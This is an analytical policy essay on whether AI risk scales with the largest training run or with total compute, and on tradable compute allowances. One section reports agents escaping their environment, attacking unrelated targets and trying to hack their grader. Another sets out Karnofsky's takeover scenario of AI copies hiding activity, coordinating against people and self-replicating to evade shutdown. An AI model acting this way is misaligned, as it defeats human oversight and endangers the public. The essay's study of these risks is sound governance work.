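# Whether AI Risk Grows with the Largest Training Run or with Total Compute, and What That Means for Tradable Compute Allowances

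## Training runs, total compute and tradable allowances

Compute, in AI policy, means the computing power used to train and run AI models. It is one of the main inputs to AI, along with data, algorithms and skilled people, and probably the easiest for a government to control. Sastry, Heim and colleagues argued in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that data and code can be copied freely, while AI chips are physical goods that a regulator can count and that come from a handful of suppliers. This has led to proposals to cap compute and make the cap tradable. A government, or a group of governments, would set a maximum and issue permits, called tradable allowances, that add up to it. Each allowance would let its owner hold or use a set amount of compute, and the owner could sell the allowance.

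Selling a compute allowance leaves the total unchanged, but it changes who has the compute and what the buyer can build. Whether that matters for safety depends on where the danger comes from, and people disagree about this. On the largest-run view, catastrophic risk depends mainly on the size of the largest training run, the computation that produces one model. On the total-compute view, it depends mainly on how much compute everyone has combined and how widely people use it: how many copies of a model are running, how fast automated research goes, and how many actors can get hold of dangerous abilities.

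Three kinds of extreme catastrophe are at issue: AI systems might pursue goals of their own that people can no longer correct (loss of control), someone might use a model to kill on a large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon (mass-casualty misuse), or a small group might use AI to seize power. Sastry and colleagues list biological weapons, deliberate harm by misaligned AI and human disempowerment among the extreme risks. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues add in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that control over compute is itself a political resource, so centralising it invites abuse by companies and governments, including regulators.

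### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Training runs take so many of these that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

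Chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts instead use H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. The research group Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing the 8-bit speed on its specification sheet by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second (*AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026).

Chips are a stock and operations are a flow. A company holds so many chips on a given day, and those chips perform so many operations over a year. The link between the two is

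operations per year = chips × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved × seconds in a year.

One H100-equivalent running at full speed would perform about 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. In practice, chips perform far fewer because they sit idle until data arrives or other chips finish, and because they break down.

A training run draws on the flow of compute, so the same run can be done on 6,000 chips in three weeks or on 600 chips in seven months. A cap on chips therefore limits how fast a company can train a model of a given size, but limits the size only to the extent that the company is unwilling to wait longer. Published schemes differ on whether to cap the stock or the flow. The "Plan A" of Larsen and colleagues, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), would auction permits to build compute, which is a stock. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes rationing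 the operations that companies use to run models, which are a flow.

### One model from start to finish

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives unusually full figures for Beam, a model from the company Reflection. Beam is open-weight, which means anyone can download its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and run the model.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model is trained on text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Beam was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific material, some of it repeated. It has 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for any one token. The usual rule of thumb, which *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) spells out, is 2 FLOP per parameter per token to run a model and 6 to train it, because training also requires computing how to adjust each parameter. Counting only active parameters, Beam's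 pre-training took 6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order was 10^26 FLOP, about 30 times as much.

Reflection's training run took 21.9 days on 6,144 Nvidia GB300 chips, roughly 14,000 H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed. At their theoretical peak, those chips could have performed about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so the run achieved about 13% of peak. Some of the shortfall came from interruptions, from which the job had to recover 103 times.

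Beam's post-training followed a short intermediate stage that extended the amount of text it can handle at once to a million tokens. In post-training, the model first learned to imitate worked examples. It then went through reinforcement learning, in which it attempted tasks, an automatic check scored each attempt, and training made high-scoring behavior more likely. Beam made more than 100 million attempts at tasks such as repairing software, using about 10,500 chips over four weeks. This took around 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training.

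For every reinforcement-learning chip that adjusted the model, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran the model to produce attempts. Running a trained model is called inference, and a lot of inference compute now goes into making models as well as running chatbots for customers.

Reinforcement learning also makes the size of a training run harder to state, because a regulator who counts chip-days can get a different answer from one who counts operations. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model generates, 6 more to learn from it, and another 2 if a reference copy of the model also scores it. Generation would then be a quarter of the operations or less, but in Beam's case it took about four-fifths of the chips. Much of the gap probably arises because chips do fewer operations per second in inference than in training, a difference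 that Denain and Wu (2026) include in their cost estimates in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. So although Beam's reinforcement learning took twice as many chip-days as its pre-training, it may have used no more FLOP.

Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training after pre-training typically needs much less compute than pre-training itself. This is not true of Beam, but it is still true of some small models. EngGPT2 (2026) used roughly 235,000 of about 250,000 chip-hours for pre-training.

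The last stage is deployment, when the model runs inference for users. Beam uses about 4.7 × 10^10 FLOP per token, so the compute used to pre-train it would be enough to process about 71 trillion tokens in deployment. An open-weight model can run on anyone's chips. Before release, Reflection assessed Beam for biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence, and rated it "Limited" in all four, meaning that Reflection saw no material shift in the balance between attack and defence.

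### From one run to the total

Total compute covers everything that everyone under a cap holds or uses, for training, research and inference together. Any single run is a small part of it, even inside the company that does the run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took 9.6% of this. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went on experiments, on generating training data and on models that nobody outside ever saw. (These are shares of money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the shares of FLOP could look different.)

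AI laboratories use only part of their compute for research and development. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates the company's capacity at the end of that year at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, plus or minus 0.5 million. Anthropic devoted a larger share to R&D, spending $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports.

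*Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The five AI developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. If all 16 million had worked for a year as efficiently as Reflection's cluster, they could have repeated Beam's pre-training more than 15,000 times. Beam is far from the largest model, and closed labs publish little about their own runs, but the gap would still be wide for a much larger run. A cap on the world's total compute, set anywhere near today's level, would therefore barely constrain any one run, while a limit on the size of a run would leave most of the world's compute unrestricted.

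The size of the largest training run depends on how much compute one developer can direct at one job, whether owned or rented. Five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. A law that gave allowances to chip owners would give these two laboratories almost none, but they could still train very large models on rented machines.

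### How cap-and-trade works

Tradable permits come from pollution control. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *How Do Emissions Trading Programs Work?* explains that the regulator caps total emissions and divides the cap into allowances, which it gives away or auctions. In the agency's Acid Rain Program, one allowance covers one ton of sulphur dioxide in one year. A power plant with allowances left over can sell them or bank them for later. At the end of the period, each plant must hold enough allowances to cover its monitored emissions. A plant that falls short pays a penalty and forfeits future allowances equal to the shortfall.

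Economists like tradable allowances because the reduction happens where it is cheapest. In a two-plant example that *Implementing EPA's Clean Power Plan* reproduces, both plants gain if plant A sells its unused allowances to plant B at any price between $2,500 and $5,000. Below that range, A would not recover the cost of its cut, and above it, B would spend less by making the cut itself. Trading keeps total pollution at the cap and costs the two plants less than if the regulator had ordered equal cuts. The regulator also doesn't need to know what a cut costs at either plant, because the price reveals it.

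The argument applies easily to compute. If a firm that gets little value from its chips sells allowances to one that gets a lot, society gets more from the same total compute. Christoph makes this case for a market in permits for high-stakes training runs in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*.

Tradable allowances assume that a unit does the same harm whoever uses it. This is true of carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere, so a ton warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted. But when a pollutant harms people near its source, selling an allowance moves the harm to where the buyer emits, and trading can concentrate it in one town even though the total stays the same.

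Where location matters, EPA's programmes add limits that trading cannot remove, such as a cap on how far a state may exceed its budget or a maximum emission rate for an individual unit. The counterpart for compute would be a per-run ceiling, a limit on any one training run that a developer could not raise by buying allowances. Whether compute needs such a ceiling depends on whether it behaves like carbon dioxide or like a local pollutant. The analogy with emissions does not establish which, and Christoph himself concedes that "Compute is not harm".

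When a large laboratory buys a small firm's allowances, the small firm switches off some of its chips and the laboratory switches on the same amount of computing power. Total compute does not change, but the laboratory can now train a bigger model in the same number of weeks. A regulator can ignore the sale if the equal-harm assumption holds for compute. But if danger grows with the largest run, the sale may have made everyone less safe without breaching the cap.

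Experience with pollution allowances is weak evidence that such purchases would be rare. According to EPA's *Frequent Questions*, the biggest polluters made large cuts of their own before they bought allowances from others. But sulphur is an unwanted by-product of generating electricity, whereas AI laboratories want more compute. Compute already changes hands in this direction with no cap in force. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year, as Epoch AI recounts. However, Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast at the time, and a company in that position may want the extra chips mostly to serve its customers, in which case its largest training run need not grow.

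## The case that the largest training run sets the risk

The largest-run view starts from scaling laws, the observed relationship between the compute that goes into a model and how well the model predicts text. Developers measure prediction error as loss, which is lower when a model gave a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls as a power of training compute:

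loss ∝ compute^−0.05,

as long as the model and its data grow along with the compute. Ten times the compute cuts loss by about 11%, and the next factor of ten cuts it by another 11%.

Lower loss can be dangerous because it tends to bring new abilities. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that scaling laws predict that general cognitive ability rises with computing power, and that more than ten years of evidence supports them. He thinks another year or two of this trend would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

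Many of these abilities are dual-use. A model that helps engineers find security holes also helps people who want to break in. More capable models also get more users and more responsibility, so their failures can do more harm.

Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that small improvements in loss can come with jumps in ability, or at least apparent jumps, because people often care about all-or-nothing results. Suppose a task has 50 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60% of attempts. Making a weapon is roughly this kind of task, so a model could go from useless to useful for it over a fairly small range of training compute.

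A developer can forecast the loss of its next model quite well without knowing what the model will be able to do. Nobody can predict the size at which a given danger will appear. But if models become more capable as they get larger, the danger should appear first in the largest model, which also goes furthest beyond what people have tested.

### Why the run is the place to intervene

A dangerous model has to exist before anyone can copy, steal or misuse it. Training is slower and more conspicuous than copying. Pre-training Beam took three weeks on thousands of chips, but the finished model would fit on a one-terabyte drive with a little compression. Once the file has been released or stolen, a regulator has no practical way to get it back.

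The regulator could also intervene before a run starts, when there is no model yet to steal. Heim and Koessler point out that companies plan large runs carefully because they are expensive, and that anyone who knows a model's design and the amount of training data can calculate the compute in advance.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung come close to the largest-run view in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They write that the most serious risks could stem largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or whether to release a model.

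People who want to stop the training run itself think that testing the finished model may come too late, because a thief could take the model from the laboratory or it could cause harm while its developer is still working on it. If a model could do no harm until its release, it would be better to let the company finish and test it before deciding, since a regulator learns much more from testing a model than from counting the operations used to train it.

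There is now some evidence for the second possibility. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The economic damage was minimal. The incident only partly supports the largest-run view, though, because Amodei was alarmed by a swarm of agents working together, and the size of a swarm depends on how much compute is available to run it.

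### Compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler give six reasons why training compute makes a good trigger for regulation. It tracks risk, through the chain from loss to ability and from ability to harm. It is easy to calculate. It is hard to evade, because with a given design and training method, a developer who uses less compute gets a weaker model, but might be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model less capable. A regulator can know the figure before training begins. Outsiders, such as the cloud company that rents out the chips, can check it without seeing the model or its data. Finally, it tracks the cost of training, so a threshold leaves small developers alone. Heim and Koessler put the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run at about $70 million in 2024, using a rental price they admit was optimistic.

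Only the first of the six is about risk, because the other five are about convenience and would be true even if compute had nothing to do with risk.

Training compute is only loosely connected to risk. Compute correlates with loss, loss with ability, and ability with risk, but each correlation is imperfect, and the errors add up. On some tasks, larger models have done worse than smaller ones. The harm an ability leads to also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with attacks. Some models trained with a lot of compute will be harmless, and some small ones could be dangerous. Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk" and would use it only as an initial filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Safeguards would then be based on tests of the model itself.

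Koessler and colleagues take the same position. They distinguish thresholds based on compute, capabilities and estimated risk. They consider risk thresholds ideal, but because nobody can yet estimate the risk from AI reliably, they recommend that companies rely mostly on capability thresholds. Compute is a less direct measure of risk than capability, and they conclude that it should not determine whether a risky activity goes ahead.

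This is a problem for anyone who wants a per-run ceiling, which would stop a run because of its compute alone. The best reply is probably that the alternatives aren't available in time. Before a run there is no model to test, only the developer's forecasts of what it will be able to do. A regulator should use compute as a filter and wait for the tests if a mistake could be corrected after training. But if the mistake might be irreversible, a crude measure available before the run could be more useful than a good one available only afterwards, even though the crude measure will stop some harmless models.

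### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Lawmakers have mostly used compute as a filter. The exception is a draft treaty from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. Ruiloba Portilla (2026) describes the treaty's three limits in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*.

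| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk; the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Applies to new models since August 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | The developer had to notify the government and share safety-test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
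| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents; the largest companies must also publish a safety framework | In force since January 2026 |
| MIRI draft treaty, monitoring | 10^22 | Declaration, approval and oversight of the run | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty, post-training | 10^23 | Ban on the post-training run | Proposal |
| MIRI draft treaty, strict limit | 10^24 | Ban on the training run | Proposal |

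The two laws in force let developers train a model of any size if they meet the duties for that size. Only the draft treaty would forbid a training run for using too much compute.

Beam's pre-training used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than three times what the draft treaty from MIRI's team would allow, but only a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The treaty would therefore ban a model whose dangers Reflection rated as limited and that neither law singles out for special scrutiny.

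Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, the stricter the requirement, the higher the threshold should be. The draft treaty has the strictest requirement but a much lower threshold than either law. This makes sense only if you think missing one dangerous model would be far worse than stopping a great many harmless ones, as MIRI's team more or less does.

The low limits also weaken the argument that large runs are easy to see. At the efficiency of Reflection's cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks would need more than 400,000 H100-equivalents, which would be very hard to hide. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 250 of them for a year, and a run at the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP needs two or three for a year. Enforcing the draft treaty would therefore mean tracking quite small groups of chips all over the world.

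The rules also differ on what counts as training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Their reasons are that research on scaling laws is about pre-training, that developers repeat post-training many times, and that post-training used little compute, usually about 1% of the amount used in pre-training and 14% in the largest case they knew of among language models. The last reason no longer holds for a model like Beam, whose reinforcement learning very probably exceeded the draft treaty's post-training limit, even counting only the chips that adjusted the model. The EU's law also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

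A threshold that counts only pre-training would also leave developers free to improve existing models. In research that Heim and Koessler cite, improvements after pre-training were worth as much as 5 to 20 times the original training compute. A separate limit on post-training, like the one in the draft treaty, would cover this case. Developers can also get better results from a finished model by running it for longer, which no training threshold covers.

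What any fixed threshold covers also changes over time. The compute in the largest runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2023, and at that rate it would grow from the EU's threshold to California's in only about 20 months. Heim and Koessler see reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. The reasons to raise it are that cheaper chips bring more and more small developers above it, and that experience may show that models of a given size are harmless.

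### How companies acted on the idea in late 2026

AI companies began to talk openly about slowing down in September 2026. According to Curi and colleagues, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. In the same month, Amodei proposed "pacing", or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. His plan had three steps: giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

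Amodei also explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone effectively or carry out cyberattacks, so there was little to learn from studying them. His reasoning fits the largest-run view well, since it treats small models as hardly worth worrying about and places the danger at some future level of ability.

On November 30, Anthropic applied the idea to a particular run. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlined a law with five elements, including a speed limit on AI systems improving AI and the pacing of the frontier. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, which gives two main reasons: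 to protect the model's parameters better against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to work such as alignment.

Anthropic thus treated the start of pre-training as the moment to check whether its safeguards were good enough, in line with the largest-run view. However, it did not set a limit in FLOP, and was waiting for better security and alignment. This is close to what Koessler and colleagues advise.

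It is hard to say how much a six-week delay achieves. Amodei calls it very substantial, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the largest runs still grow fourfold a year, they grow only about 17% in six weeks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one set of models and would use the time and compute to post-train them. Even if the delay is sincere, it postpones one large run without reducing total compute, because Anthropic still has just as many chips.

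Anthropic's other measure restricts what the company does with a model after training it. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The wait addresses Amodei's fear that AI systems will soon speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. A limit on the size of a training run would address that fear only indirectly.

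On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before it passed each one. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a limit that rises only after a developer has met a condition can still hold the developer back. But much depends on who decides that the condition has been met and how they measure capability. OpenAI suggested a measure based on loss. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, raised objections and offered to collaborate.

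Both companies therefore accept that much of the danger lies in the next, more capable model, but neither proposal relies on a cap on the compute in a run. Both proposals also differ greatly from MIRI's draft treaty. Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then get ahead. In September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out even a pause, arguing that China would not join one. A limit on the largest run protects people only if it covers whoever would otherwise carry out that run.

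### A billion small uses and one large run

If the largest-run view is right, most of what people do with AI hardly matters for catastrophic risk. If a model is unable to help with a task, it will fail even if a billion people ask, and more chips and copies will only produce the failures faster. A single run above the danger size may be enough to create the risk, because its owner, or anyone who steals the finished model, can copy it at almost no cost.

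The largest-run view depends on small models being unable to do the dangerous thing, not merely bad at it. Suppose each use of a small model carries an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to catastrophe. A billion uses then add up to a risk of about 0.1%. If the chance is one in a billion, they add up to 63%. The view therefore needs the risk per use to be near zero below some model size and to rise steeply above it. The 50-step task shows how such a rise could happen, but even there the weaker model succeeded once in 200 attempts, and someone with enough compute could let it try repeatedly.

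If risk rises steeply enough with the size of a training run, how developers divide their compute matters far more than how much they use in total. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26. If models become capable of causing a catastrophe somewhere between those two sizes, only the larger run produces a model that could cause one.

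## The case that total compute sets the risk

A trained model does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes chips. Three different arguments for the total-compute view start from this fact, and people often conflate them.

The copies argument is that harm and power grow with the number of AI systems at work. It comes mainly from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The research argument is that more chips make automated AI research faster, so much more capable systems might arrive before anyone is ready for them. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of how AI might develop, projects that the leading company will put most of its compute into such research in 2027. The spread argument is that cheap and plentiful compute puts dangerous abilities in more hands. For example, Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*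 (2025) that if models get better when they use more compute on each answer, more models will be good enough for someone who wants only a few answers about biological weapons.

These arguments are about different quantities. The number of copies depends on the total compute available for inference. Research speed depends on how much compute a leading developer can put into R&D, and spread depends on how many people can afford enough compute to be dangerous. If one laboratory bought nearly all the world's chips, that would alarm people who worry about research speed but might relieve those who worry about spread.

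### Karnofsky's argument

Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, that even AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. Earlier writers such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined a takeover by a superintelligence, a system so much smarter than people that it could manipulate them at will or invent overwhelming weapons.

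Suppose a company trains a model that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training takes far more compute than running, so the chips that trained the model can run a great many copies of it. Karnofsky bases his figures on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain as a guide to how much compute AI might need. He assumes 10^30 FLOP to train the model and 10^14 FLOP/s to run each copy:

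10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The training compute could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the size of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run on less compute, so their number might grow quickly.

Karnofsky asks only whether AI systems could defeat people, leaving aside whether they would want to. He thinks a large population of AIs could probably avoid having their servers switched off, for example by persuading human allies to rent servers for them, or by hiding what they were doing on a company's own machines. He admits this part is speculative.

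Another objection is that many companies and governments would have AI systems, which would keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this doesn't help if the AIs coordinate with one another against people: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." This is the total-compute view, but the reply depends on systems from rival developers taking the same side. If they didn't, who had the chips would matter a great deal, and the world total would be a less useful measure of the risk.

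Karnofsky also considers a world in which people are cautious and run only a few human-level systems. He describes this world with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". With plenty of chips around, a single escaped system could break into servers, copy itself, and earn money to rent more. Even chips that nobody is using for advanced AI would then add to the danger, which is a reason to cap the stock of chips instead of the operations that AI companies perform.

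He returned to the argument in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, which Wiblin and Harris (2023) published as *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*.

### How many copies a training run could support

Karnofsky's hypothetical run is 10,000 times the size of California's threshold. The same sum for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which is at the threshold, gives a smaller but still very large number. Suppose the run lasts 100 days and produces a model with 100 billion active parameters. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the model needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP for each token. (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a term that grows with the length of the text, so long documents cost more.)

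- Speed of the chips during training: 10^26 FLOP ÷ 8.64 million seconds ≈ 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- Tokens they could produce: 1.2 × 10^19 ÷ (2 × 10^11) ≈ 6 × 10^7 per second
- Copies at 50 tokens per second each: 6 × 10^7 ÷ 50 ≈ 1.2 million

So the chips could run about a million copies, each writing around the clock and much faster than anyone can type. For comparison, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2024 that the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, a figure that Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses as its starting point. It would take only about 23,000 such copies to generate that many tokens.

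According to Ord, Dario Amodei estimated in 2024 that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The calculation here gives a number at the bottom of that range.

In practice the number would be lower, because chips do fewer operations per second in inference than in training. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15 to 35% of a chip's peak speed. For reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, they give 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. If we take the middle of each range, the chips could run about 500,000 copies using the main-text figures and about 150,000 using those in the appendix.

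The number of copies also depends on the amount of training data. Each token takes three times as much compute in training as in running the model, so the compute for pre-training is always enough to run the model on three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A run of 10^26 FLOP with 100 billion active parameters implies about 170 trillion training tokens, seven times as many as in Beam's pre-training. If the developer used only as many tokens as Beam's pre-training did, the model would have 700 billion active parameters and the chips could run only about 165,000 copies, even with no loss of efficiency.

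A larger run doesn't always mean more copies. By the same method, the chips that pre-trained Beam could run about 750,000 copies of it, although that run used only a thirtieth as much compute.

The owner of a model is not limited to the chips that trained it, either. Once the model exists,

number of copies = chips × speed achieved per chip ÷ compute per copy.

A copy of the 100-billion-parameter model needs about 10^13 FLOP/s to write 50 tokens a second. An H100-equivalent running at 10% of its peak provides 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for ten copies. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could have run about 17 million copies if they had done nothing else. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation worldwide could have run 160 million copies, or 16 million of the more demanding copies that Karnofsky had in mind.

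The size of the training run affects the result of this formula only indirectly, because larger runs tend to produce larger models, and each copy of a larger model needs more compute.

### If each answer needs more compute

Ord points out that these numbers apply to a model that needs little compute to run. If a model has to work for longer on each task to reach a given level of ability, and so needs 100 times as much inference, the company could use the same chips to run 10,000 copies instead of a million, or a million copies at a hundredth of the speed. Either way, the chips do a hundredth as much work in a day.

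This could make the arrival of human-level AI less sudden. The first such systems might cost more to run than the people they could replace, so they wouldn't immediately earn the money to rent more chips. Karnofsky's population of AIs would then grow slowly at first, and governments and safety researchers would have a chance to study the systems before they had much effect on the world.

Ord's point makes the copies argument less frightening but total compute more important. The more inference each task needs, the more an AI system's power depends on its operator's access to chips. Ord expects stealing a model to become less attractive, since the thief would still have to pay to run it.

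The reduction applies only if the extra inference happens in deployment. A laboratory could instead use it during development, by having a model think at length about many problems and training the next model on the results. If the next model learned to give equally good answers quickly, the number of copies would go back up.

### How AI companies divide their compute

AI companies can run copies only on chips that aren't being used for something else. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic have divided their compute.

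| Company and year | All R&D | Final training runs (part of R&D) | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 74% | 7% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | unknown | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | unknown | 40% |

These figures are rough. The 2024 OpenAI figures come from investor documents that included projections for the end of the year. They also leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products, so the true share of inference was higher. Elsewhere, Epoch AI uses a figure of 40% for inference at OpenAI after GPT-5 came out. Epoch AI deduced the Anthropic inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion.

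Anthropic reported in its stock-market filing that compute cost it $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). That is more than four-fifths of what Epoch AI estimates the company spent on compute in all of 2025. But the total doesn't show how much went on inference, because the reported expense covers more than serving customers, as the market-research firm Sacra notes.

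Inference took a larger share at some older and bigger companies. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite figures of 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 and 65% for a language model at Meta in 2022. Both companies had products with billions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic still spend about as much on developing models as on running them, or more.

Training and inference compute may be roughly balanced because laboratories can trade one for the other. Epoch AI argues that a laboratory able to do this should use comparable amounts of compute for each. For example, a laboratory that used far more for inference could train a smaller model for longer, which would take more training compute but reduce the compute needed for every answer. If this argument is right, training and inference compute will tend to grow together, and it will be hard to tell from experience which of them causes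 the harm.

### A rule that counts only training

A rule that counted only final training runs would have covered about 7% of OpenAI's compute in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5, although developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. A regulator who compared only those two runs would have recorded a decline while OpenAI's total compute was growing. The company's R&D spending on compute was due to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that its total computing capacity, and with it its capacity to run copies of its models, more than quadrupled over the course of 2025, from 386,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents.

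This would not bother people who hold the largest-run view, since the rule would measure what they care about, but it would miss nearly all of the risk that concerns people who worry about copies.

A regulator could count all the compute used for R&D, which would have covered half to three-quarters of the compute at these two companies, but someone would have to decide what counts as R&D. When a model generates training data for its successor, the chips are doing inference for the purpose of training. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, adds that agents that keep learning as they work make training and inference even harder to tell apart. It is also unclear what counts as a single run of inference, because one agent can store its results for another to use later.

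Much of the compute could soon be in this grey area. AI 2027 predicted that in 2027 the leading company would use 20% of its compute to generate training data and 35% for research experiments. Running the AI researchers would take only another 5 to 10%.

A laboratory could also respond to a limit on training by moving chips to inference and running more copies of the models it already had. A cap on total compute covers both uses, so the regulator doesn't need to know what each chip is used for. But the cap restricts a hospital's chatbot as much as a dangerous experiment.

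### A million copies of a harmless model

The main objection to the copies argument is that a million copies of a harmless model are still harmless. Reflection rated Beam's dangers as limited, and running 750,000 copies of the model would not make it able to design a pathogen.

This is right about weak models, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky, who assumes that each copy is about as capable as a skilled person. He claims that the number of copies matters once a model is capable enough. An AI system with the abilities of a good software engineer is a useful employee on its own, but a hundred million copies working together against people would threaten civilization.

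Training largely determines what one copy of a model can do, while total compute limits how many copies can run at once. Karnofsky's argument depends on both, because a large training run has to produce a human-level model before hundreds of millions of copies can exist. One can therefore consistently support a limit on the largest run, to delay the first sufficiently capable model, and a limit on total compute, to restrict the number of copies if someone trains that model anyway.

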